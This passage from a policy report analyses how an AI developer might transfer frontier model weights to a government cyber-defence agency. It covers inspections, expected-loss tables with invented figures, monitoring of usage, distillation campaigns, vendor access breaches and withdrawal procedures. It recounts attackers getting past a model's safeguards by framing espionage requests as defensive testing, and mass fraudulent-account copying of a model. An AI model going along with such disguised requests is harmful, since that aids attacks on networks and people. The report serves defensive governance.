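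| Law: an official may authorise tests on each system, and the provider may inspect the site | Law and contract in force, and a completed visit | Draft law or letter of intent | Met |
| Law: an export licence covers the site, the contractor and its staff | The licence, confirmed by the office that issued it | An official's assurance that it is coming | Granted for hosted access only |

Hosted access requires only the traceable requests, the legal authority and the licence, because the provider keeps the weights and can itself stop the model. The agency meets all three requirements.

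Policy documents can describe rules that nobody follows, as the Pentagon learned when it let contractors certify their own computer security. Mitch and colleagues report that auditors who checked a sample in 2019 found contractors without multi-factor login and with poor protection for sensitive information. A defence official told Inside Cybersecurity that about 75% of companies had failed in a couple of hundred government assessments and took far too long to close the gaps. Those companies may not be typical of all contractors, but they had good reason to know the rules.

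The provider has to judge the legal conditions from documents, so it accepts only final versions. The Pentagon's current rules, published in the US government's online regulations (the eCFR), also reject drafts and unapproved policies as evidence. They require contractors to compute a digital fingerprint of each evidence file and keep the files for six years. The provider should adopt this requirement, because after a theft both sides will have reasons to give different accounts of the inspection.

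### Why an average would pass the agency

Suppose a consultant turns the same inspection into scores out of 100. The agency gets 95 for its building and network, 95 for its hardware, 90 for operation, 90 for monitoring and 30 for control of insiders. The average is 80 and the pass mark is 75, so the agency passes.

The average would still be 75 if the insider score fell to 5. Stronger outer defenses do not compensate for this weakness, because the custodians are allowed past them. Operation also scored 90 even though the night drill took 70 minutes, and hardware scored 95 even though the key server was unprotected.

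Giving the insider score more weight helps only a little. If it counts double, the average drops to about 72 and the agency fails. But the agency could then raise its other four scores to 100, leave the insider score at 30, and pass with an average of 77.

The Pentagon's scheme for contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), avoids this problem by combining a score with minimum conditions. At the second of its three levels, a contractor starts with 110 points, one for each requirement, and loses one, three or five points for each requirement it fails. A contractor with at least 80% of the points can get a conditional pass while it fixes the rest. However, it can postpone only one-point requirements, with an exception for weak encryption, and it cannot postpone six named requirements, which include escorting visitors and keeping records of who enters the building. A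 contractor whose only failure was having no multi-factor login for anyone would score 105 out of 110, or 95%, but it would not get the conditional pass because that failure loses five points.

This precedent is only partly in force. Outside assessments were due to become compulsory for many new contracts on 10 November 2026, but in July the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced their suspension and left self-assessment in place. According to SecurityWeek, officials cited a shortage of approved assessors, among other reasons. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* gives the government's cost estimates for small businesses as $593,800 with an outside assessment and about $388,600 without one. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined steps to fix the scheme's long-standing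 problems.

MeriTalk reports complaints about cost, the burden on small firms and a poor fit with factories, none of which undermines the scoring rule. But the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also said that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment describes a single point in time. Her criticism applies to the invented inspection too, since a custodian who refuses an improper request in April may agree to one in August. The agency will therefore have to repeat the exercises after delivery.

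### Comparing the options by expected loss

The provider can compare the options that meet the minimum conditions by estimating each one's expected yearly loss, which is the yearly chance of theft multiplied by the damage a theft would do. If a theft would do $10 billion of damage worldwide, a site with a 1% yearly chance of theft has an expected yearly loss of $100 million, and a site with a 5% chance has one of $500 million, which is $400 million more.

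The table also includes an assumed yearly benefit from the flaws the agency would find and fix. It leaves out stolen logins and the use of the model's answers to imitate it, both of which are possible under every option.

| Option (all figures invented) | Added yearly chance of theft | Expected loss per year | Benefit per year | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access, plus an open model on the classified network | 0% | $0 | $180 million | $180 million |
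| Sealed deployment after the gaps close | 1% | $100 million | $300 million | $200 million |
| Sealed deployment with the gaps open | 3% | $300 million | $300 million | $0 |
| Full custody after the gaps close | 5% | $500 million | $310 million | −$190 million |

A sealed deployment with the gaps closed has the highest net benefit, but only by $20 million a year. If a theft would do $13 billion of damage instead of $10 billion, the sealed deployment's net benefit falls to $170 million and hosted access becomes the better option. The same happens if the chance of theft is 1.3% instead of 1%.

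If an open equivalent is about to appear, a theft might do only $2 billion of damage. In that case, every option that puts weights at the site beats hosted access, and even full custody has a net benefit of $210 million. If a theft would do $50 billion of damage, hosted access is the only option in the table with a positive net benefit.

The case against full custody is less sensitive to the assumptions. Compared with a sealed deployment, full custody adds $10 million of benefit and four percentage points to the risk of theft, so it is better only if a theft would do less than $250 million of damage. The difference in risk would be smaller if the agency's government were willing to open the machines and extract the weights. But even if the difference were one percentage point, full custody would be better only if a theft would do less than $1 billion of damage.

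Delivering immediately, while the agency closes its gaps, is harder to judge. Suppose closing the gaps and holding a rehearsal take ten months. At 3% a year, the chance of theft in that time is about 2.5%, for an expected loss of $250 million. The sealed deployment would bring $100 million more benefit over those ten months than hosted access with an open model. Waiting is therefore better if a theft would do more than $4 billion of damage. It would under the main assumption, but not if an open equivalent is close.

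### When the estimates cannot decide

Nobody has measured the probabilities in the table. Hurel and colleagues note that developers and others disclose few incidents involving frontier models, and that no comprehensive framework exists for reporting them. The damage estimates have no firmer basis. Mitch and colleagues point out that frontier AI offers very few precedents for how a private company's security failure can harm society, unlike nuclear and electric power.

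Experience would take a long time to show that the risk of theft is low. Suppose ten sites hold weights for three years and nobody detects a theft. By the rule used earlier for pilots, the provider can be 95% confident only that each site's yearly chance of theft is below about 10%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 site-years without a detected theft, or 30 years at ten sites. Even then, a theft could have gone undetected, and attackers' abilities would have changed.

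If the provider can only narrow the yearly chance to between 0.3% and 10%, and the damage to between $1 billion and $100 billion, the expected loss is between $3 million and $10 billion a year. That range is too wide to decide between hosted access and a sealed deployment. The provider should instead rely on the minimum conditions and start with hosted access, the option it can reverse.

The calculation still helps people find out what they disagree about. If the agency favours a sealed deployment and the provider's security team opposes it, they can compare their assumptions about damage, theft and benefit. They may find that they agree about the site but disagree about how soon an open equivalent will appear. The provider also has to include damage to outsiders, because a company that counted only its own lost sales might use a figure far below $10 billion and would then approve almost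 any transfer.

### A conditional verdict with dates

On 3 May 2027 the provider approves hosted access, offers a sealed deployment if the agency closes three named gaps, and refuses full custody.

| Date (invented) | Step | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2027 | Hosted access begins | 20 named people, unclassified programs only |
| 29 October 2027 | Deadline for the three gaps | Two-person rule, key server and night shutdown |
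| 8–12 November 2027 | Second inspection | Repeat of the failed tests and a sample of the others |
| 15 November 2027 to 15 February 2028 | Rehearsal on the classified network | Encrypted open model, run as the closed one would be |
| 1 March 2028 | Decision on the sealed deployment | All ten conditions met, including the licence |
| 3 May 2028 | Hosted approval expires | Renewal only after a fresh review |

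Each gap has an owner and a budget. The agency fits locks that require two badges, retrains its custodians and staffs every night shift with someone who has the authority to stop the model. The provider supplies a tamper-resistant case for the key server, and the agency pays for it. If any gap is still open after 29 October, the offer of a sealed deployment lapses and the agency has to apply again. Hosted access continues, because it does not depend on those conditions.

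The American contractor rules use a similar time limit. According to the Federal Register (2025), a conditional pass lasts no more than 180 days, and under the eCFR it expires unless a further assessment confirms that the contractor has closed its gaps. During those 180 days, the contractor can win work and handle sensitive information. The provider's verdict is stricter because the agency gets no closed weights until it has fixed its gaps.

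The contract for hosted access can also require the customer to report any dangerous ability it discovers to the developer within a set number of hours, as Hurel and colleagues recommend for outside evaluators. The invented contract allows 24 hours, because other customers may be using the same model and the provider may need to change its filters quickly.

By March 2028 the model the agency requested will be more than a year old. If open models still trail by about six months, one of them will probably match it. The provider should therefore repeat the comparison with its newest model and the best open model available then. If the open model handles the 160 classified programs well enough, the agency may no longer want the sealed deployment. The work on the building would still be useful, because the agency needs to protect the list of flaws whichever model finds them.

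Full custody has no date because no repair would change the decision. The agency can apply again if it finds a task that requires readable weights, and it would then face a new inspection against stricter conditions.

### Signs that an assessment is going wrong

The clearest warning sign is a delivery date set before the inspection report was written. If the agency's minister had announced in January that the model would be running by September, the inspectors would have known that everyone wanted them to find the agency ready. The contract should start the delivery period on the day the agency meets its last condition.

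Early access can create the same pressure without any announcement. Small Wars Journal describes an arrangement between Anthropic and the US National Security Agency as an example of governments securing access to frontier models before formal rules are in place, and mentions Anthropic's apparent willingness to place staff inside the agency. Once people rely on a model every day, refusing to continue becomes much harder, and a developer's staff on site may come to share the customer's priorities. The arrangement is not evidence that anyone skipped a security check.

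Waivers are sometimes necessary, but a waiver without an end date amounts to a lower standard. If the provider excused the slow night shift "until staffing improves", nobody would have to improve it. In a sealed deployment, the provider can enforce the end date by making the decryption key expire on the same day.

Who employs and pays the assessors can also bias their findings. An inspector who reports to the sales director, or whose bonus depends on the contract, has a reason to call a serious gap minor. An outside firm that the agency chooses and pays has a similar reason, since the agency could hire a more lenient firm next time. The provider should pay assessors the same amount whatever they find, and have them report to someone who does not sell models. The provider should also recheck some sites itself. The Pentagon keeps the right to reassess certified contractors, and its result overrides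 the earlier certificate.

A long run of passes should also raise doubts about the assessment. If half of all recipients had a serious gap on first inspection, a reliable assessment would pass ten in a row only about once in a thousand times. The provider can test its inspectors the way it tests its scanning tools, by hiding a known fault at a practice site.

Finally, someone may change a condition after seeing the result. The night shift took 70 minutes to stop the model, and the agency might argue that 90 minutes was always a more realistic limit. The agency may be right, but the provider should leave the failure on record and decide before the next inspection whether to change the limit, giving its reason in writing.

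## Monitoring use, and withdrawing a transfer

After delivery, the provider has to check whether the recipient is using the model as agreed and, if not, decide how much of the transfer to withdraw. The more control the provider gave up at the start, the harder both tasks are.

### Who sees which record

| Record | Hosted access | Sealed deployment | Full custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | Provider, if the contract allows; recipient, if it keeps a log | Recipient; provider only by agreement | Recipient |
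| Accounts and logins | Both | Recipient; provider only by agreement | Recipient |
| Changes to the model | Provider | Both, through remote attestation | Recipient |
| Outbound traffic | Provider | Recipient, which passes on the meter readings | Recipient |
| Hardware state | Provider | Both, through remote attestation | Recipient |

In a sealed deployment, attestation reveals changes to the model only if the approved software checks the weights' fingerprint each time it loads them. Under full custody, the recipient could show an inspector the approved file and run a different one.

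Requests and answers are the only direct evidence of misuse. The other records can show unusual activity, such as an account that is busy all night, but somebody still has to read the session (one user's series of requests on one task) to find out why.

### How much a sample reveals

Suppose the cyber-defence agency's staff run 30,000 sessions a month, and reviewers read a random 1% of them. If 100 of the sessions involve misuse, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If only ten do, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

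| Share reviewed | Sessions read per month | Chance of catching at least one of 100 | Chance of catching at least one of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 63% | 10% |
| 3% | 900 | 95% | 26% |
| 10% | 3,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 26% | 7,800 | over 99.9% | 95% |

At 15 minutes a session, reviewing 1% takes 75 hours a month, about half of one person's time. Reviewing 26% takes about 12 full-time staff. The table's figures also depend on reviewers recognising all the misuse they see. If they recognise only half of it, the 63% falls to 39%.

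If reviewers check a random 1% of sessions, someone who misuses the model in ten sessions a month would go ten months on average before one of them was checked. Random review is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how common misuse is, but it is unlikely to catch a careful individual quickly.

### What automated screening adds and misses

A screening program can check every session and pass the suspicious ones to human reviewers. Suppose it flags 80% of misuse and 1% of harmless sessions. In a month with 30,000 sessions, ten of them misuse, it would flag about eight of the ten and 300 harmless ones. The reviewers would read about as many sessions as in a 1% random sample, but they would find about eight cases of misuse a month instead of one every ten months or so.

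Screening programs tend to miss whole types of misuse, however. If all ten sessions use the same trick, the program may miss all ten. The agency should also keep a small random sample, because random selection doesn't depend on what the program's designers expected misuse to look like.

The espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows how hard it is to monitor use in cyber work. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the attackers tricked the model by presenting their requests as defensive security testing. The agency's engineers would send much the same requests for genuine defensive testing.

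Some misuse cannot be detected from a single session. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that used the company's model to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and nothing in an individual conversation indicated that the users believed they were talking to humans.

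The same report concludes that a filter cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields with both good and harmful uses. Anthropic wants to combine filters with checks on users and their institutions, and with stored records. Intent is easier to judge when a model is transferred to a named recipient, because the provider knows the agreed purpose. The agency said it would test 400 specific programs, so a session about any other program is worth reviewing, even if it seems harmless.

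### Reviewing use without reading secrets

The agency cannot simply hand over its sessions, because they describe unrepaired weaknesses in government networks. The two sides can choose one of four compromises or combine them.

Under local review, the recipient's cleared staff read the sessions and report the results. The provider can test these reviewers by planting invented misuse sessions among the real ones. If they find 16 of 20 planted sessions, the best estimate is that they catch 80% of such sessions, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Because few people will report their own director, reviewers should report to someone outside the unit that uses the model.

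A joint team includes the provider's staff. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the company's models will run only in the cloud, with its own safeguards in place and cleared OpenAI staff involved. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*, this arrangement lets OpenAI independently check that the customer respects the agreed limits, partly by running and updating its own classifiers. These are mostly the company's own claims about its contract. OpenAI is also an American company working for its own government, and a foreign ministry would find it much harder to clear the provider's staff.

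The recipient can also share its logs after a delay, since a flaw that the agency repaired in March, for example, is much less sensitive in June. To let the provider detect any edits made in the meantime, the recipient sends it a fingerprint of each day's log at midnight. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's content, but a log that is later changed will no longer match it. Months later, the provider picks sessions at random and asks to see them. A recipient could still leave a session out from the start, so the software in a sealed deployment should number every session and sign the daily total.

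Summaries are the least intrusive option. The recipient reports how many requests each user sent, when, and for which kinds of task. This can expose large-scale copying or a shared login, but rarely a single harmful session. Even a summary can reveal sensitive information. For example, a sudden rise in requests about one ministry's network suggests that the network is under attack.

A provider can investigate how a customer uses its services without reading the customer's content, as Microsoft did in 2025. That August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using the company's cloud to store phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft (2025) asked a law firm to review the allegations with technical help from an independent consultancy. The following month Brad Smith, the company's president, announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI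 services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. His *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* says the reviewers did not open the customer's files, but found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report in Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages.

Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. The company had its own storage records before the article appeared but apparently had no reason to examine them. A provider that agrees not to read content should therefore give the recipient's staff, and anyone else who learns of misuse, a safe way to report it.

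### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is the best-documented misuse of hosted access. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

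The numbers had grown by September, when an Anthropic report attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. At its peak the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 a day per account. An ordinary programming agent might send as many, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic says the better signal is the pattern across accounts, such as thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Closing accounts helped only briefly, because when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

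These accounts are first-hand, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China. Much of its evidence for who was responsible is unpublished. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, five of which Anthropic also accuses. This is significant support for Anthropic's account, although the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' data. China has rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The number of exchanges shows how much the companies collected, but is weak evidence of how much their models improved.

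Named recipients are easier to monitor than anonymous customers. At 10,000 exchanges a day, the agency would need 41 years to match Alibaba's total. But the DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic described in February involved only about 150,000 exchanges, which the agency's normal traffic would reach in 15 days. A daily limit therefore rules out only the largest campaigns. In a sealed deployment, where the provider doesn't see the requests, the software could count near-identical prompts inside the protected area and report the number.

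The three American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to users suspected of copying a model. That may work against anonymous accounts, but it would be dangerous for a cyber-defence agency, which could unknowingly receive worse answers and leave a hospital's network exposed. A contract with a government should require the provider to block suspicious requests openly.

The agencies also want developers and cloud companies to compare their records, because the copiers spread their work across several of them. Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked this kind of information sharing as their second most important priority for AI security. However, it would not stop every method of copying. Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese company, had bought transcripts from firms that logged other people's conversations. The agency should therefore forbid its contractor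 to keep sessions on the contractor's own systems.

### Misuse through partners and vendors

Restricting a model to trusted partners leaves fewer people to monitor, but they include each partner's staff and suppliers. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used previously leaked information to guess the model's location.

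Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had no indication that the activity went further. The other details come from Bloomberg's reporting. If they are right, the group got in by using a contractor's login and guessing an address, and did not need to steal any weights. The provider should refuse any login that isn't on the list for that model, even if the person has a valid account for something else.

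Anthropic has confirmed other kinds of indirect misuse. In one case, criminals stole a company's access key from a software supplier and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner could perhaps have noticed the extra use much sooner. A recipient should set an alert for any key that is suddenly used at unusual hours or costs more than usual.

In another case, a platform for life scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve disguised its location and used a service that stores no records of requests. Some of its users worked on making viruses more dangerous. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days, and the users kept using the models through partners that kept no records. Ministries often ask for the same "zero retention" terms, and for good reasons. A provider should agree to them only if it knows the recipient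 and has arranged for local review to replace its own.

### Withdrawal in five steps

If monitoring reveals a serious breach, the provider can withdraw the transfer in stages, usually from the mildest measure to the most severe. However, a suspected theft may justify revoking accounts and keys first.

| Step | What the provider does | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. End updates | Supplies no new models or improvements | A working model that slowly falls behind |
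| 2. Suspend accounts | Closes hosted access, for one user or for everyone | Its past answers, its own data, and anything it built with them |
| 3. Refuse keys | Lets the current key expire | The encrypted file, the machines, and a working model until the key runs out |
| 4. Recover hardware | Collects machines that it leased or lent | Machines it bought, and any readable weights stored elsewhere |
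| 5. Impose penalties | Claims damages, keeps a deposit, refuses future transfers | Every copy it made |

A provider that stops sending updates to a recipient should still send security patches. Withholding them to punish the recipient would make the provider's own weights easier to steal from the recipient's site.

Suspending accounts takes effect immediately, but it also removes any version of the model that the recipient fine-tuned on the provider's servers. The contract should specify whether the recipient gets its training examples back. In a sealed deployment on a classified network, the provider cannot revoke the current key before it expires unless someone at the site cooperates.

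Hardware is difficult to recover from a state. A court will rarely let a foreign company seize equipment from a defence ministry, and the ministry will want to destroy the drives before handing over the machines because they hold its secrets. Recovering the hardware also gains the provider little if the recipient can buy similar machines elsewhere.

Financial penalties are also hard to enforce against states, because states are hard to sue. A deposit held by a third party is easier to collect than damages, and an agreement to accept arbitration gives the provider a place to bring its claim. For a recipient with full custody of the model, the penalty most likely to matter is losing access to the next one.

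### Why nobody can verify deletion

Inspectors can verify that a particular drive no longer holds the weights. They fill it with new random data, then ask for a fingerprint of that data combined with a number they have just chosen. A drive that still held the weights would not have room for all the data, so it could not compute the right fingerprint.

However many sites inspectors search, they can't rule out copies on drives they haven't seen, including old backups that the recipient has forgotten. Fine-tuned versions and models trained on the original's outputs also make it unclear what the recipient has to delete.

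Deletion is still worth requiring, because an honest recipient that erases its known copies leaves thieves fewer places to steal from, and an official who signs a false declaration of deletion takes a personal risk. But the provider should keep treating the recipient as a possible holder until the model is no longer worth stealing.

### Turkey and the F-35

Arms suppliers have more hold over a customer after delivery, as Turkey found when it lost its place in the F-35 fighter programme. Turkey had joined in 2002, planned to buy about 100 aircraft, and made more than 900 of their parts. It also ordered Russia's S-400 air-defence system. American officials feared that the system's radar would help Russia learn to detect the F-35, and they warned for about two years that Turkey could not have both. The first S-400 parts arrived in July 2019, and within a week the United States announced Turkey's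 removal from the programme.

By then Turkey formally owned four F-35s, but they were at an American air base, where Turkish pilots were training, and they never went to Turkey. The United States could withdraw the aircraft completely because it still had them, much as the provider of a hosted model still has the weights.

If the jets had already been in Turkey, the United States could have stopped supplying spare parts, software and the data files the aircraft use to recognise threats. The jets would probably have become less useful over months or years. Cutting off support works slowly and sometimes only partially. Iran received 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution and kept some of them flying for decades with smuggled, salvaged and home-made parts.

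A sealed deployment gives the provider similar leverage because it can withhold the key, which takes effect faster than withholding spare parts. The provider has no such leverage once the recipient has full custody, because weights don't need spare parts to keep working.

Removing Turkey from the F-35 program was expensive for both sides. Turkey said it had paid about $1.4 billion, while the Pentagon estimated that finding new suppliers would cost $500 million to $600 million and kept using some Turkish parts for years. The threat of removal also failed to make Turkey give up the S-400. A provider shouldn't assume that a recipient will obey just because it has a lot to lose, and it should avoid depending on a recipient it may have to cut off.

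### The recipient's claim to continuity

An agency that defends hospitals cannot reorganise its work at short notice, so it has a fair claim to some protection against the withdrawal of a model. The June 2026 directive showed the danger of withdrawal by government order, but the most common cause is that developers retire old models. Developers can also run out of money. Woodward and Rogoyski write that most frontier developers carry a level of debt, relative to income, that few other industries would accept.

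A contract can give different notice for different reasons. The periods below are suggestions.

| Reason for withdrawal | Notice | What continues meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The provider retires the model | 12 months | Full access, and trials of the replacement |
| Late reports or a missed inspection | 30 days to put it right | Full access |
| One user's misuse | None for that user | Access for everyone else |
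| Suspected theft of weights | None | The fallback model |
| A government order | As much as the order allows | Whatever the order allows |

The agency also needs a fallback that works without the provider, such as the locally stored open model that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. Renting that model from its developer may not make the agency as independent. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic's models in ten days and presented the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. If that is true, an agency that Anthropic had cut off could have switched to Kimi and unknowingly sent its secrets to Anthropic. The service might also have failed when Anthropic closed the accounts used to forward the requests.

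Remote shutdown needs limits because attackers could target it. A hacker who took over the provider's key server could disable every recipient's model at once, perhaps just before attacking the recipients. The provider should require two people to approve any shutdown and should confirm it with the recipient by phone. Unless it suspects theft, it should also let running tasks finish, since an agent that stops halfway through repairing a network could leave it worse than before.

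These limits slow the provider down even when it is right to act. A reasonable compromise is to let the provider suspend the model immediately if it suspects theft, but require it to give written reasons within a day and undergo an independent review within a week. The provider should never be allowed to switch off a defence system without notice over a fee dispute.

### The first steps after a suspected theft

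| Time | Recipient | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Disconnects the model's machines from other networks but leaves them switched on; phones the provider | Refuses new keys to the site; suspends accounts that may be compromised |
| First day | Copies the logs to storage that local administrators cannot reach; counts the drives; lists everyone who had access | Warns other recipients that use the same equipment or software; informs the licensing government |
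| First week | Works out how much data could have left; interviews staff | Looks for copies online; assesses what a thief could do with the model |

The machines should stay on because switching them off erases their memory, which may hold the only trace of the intruder. For the same reason, technicians should not start cleaning up until investigators have made copies. Investigators will need the provider's help to read part of the memory in a sealed deployment.

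Both sides can use the outbound limit to judge how serious a breach is. If an intruder was in the system for three days, a limit of one megabyte per second would have let them take about 260 gigabytes, which is more than enough for a copy compressed by 80%. A limit of 40 kilobytes per second would have let them take about 10 gigabytes, or 1% of the file, which is probably useless by itself. These estimates hold only if the limit was working and nobody physically removed a drive.

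If the provider and the recipient cannot rule out a theft, they should assume that it happened. They cannot get the model's weights back, but the thief still needs computers and time to use them. The provider can use that time to give defenders wider access to the same model, so they can find and fix the flaws it would reveal to an attacker.

All of this depends on the recipient reporting a suspected theft promptly. An agency that expects to lose access to the model if it reports a suspicion will wait until it is certain, and a thief may need only a few hours to copy the model. The contract should promise no penalty for a prompt report, even if the site was at fault, and reserve penalties for concealing a theft.
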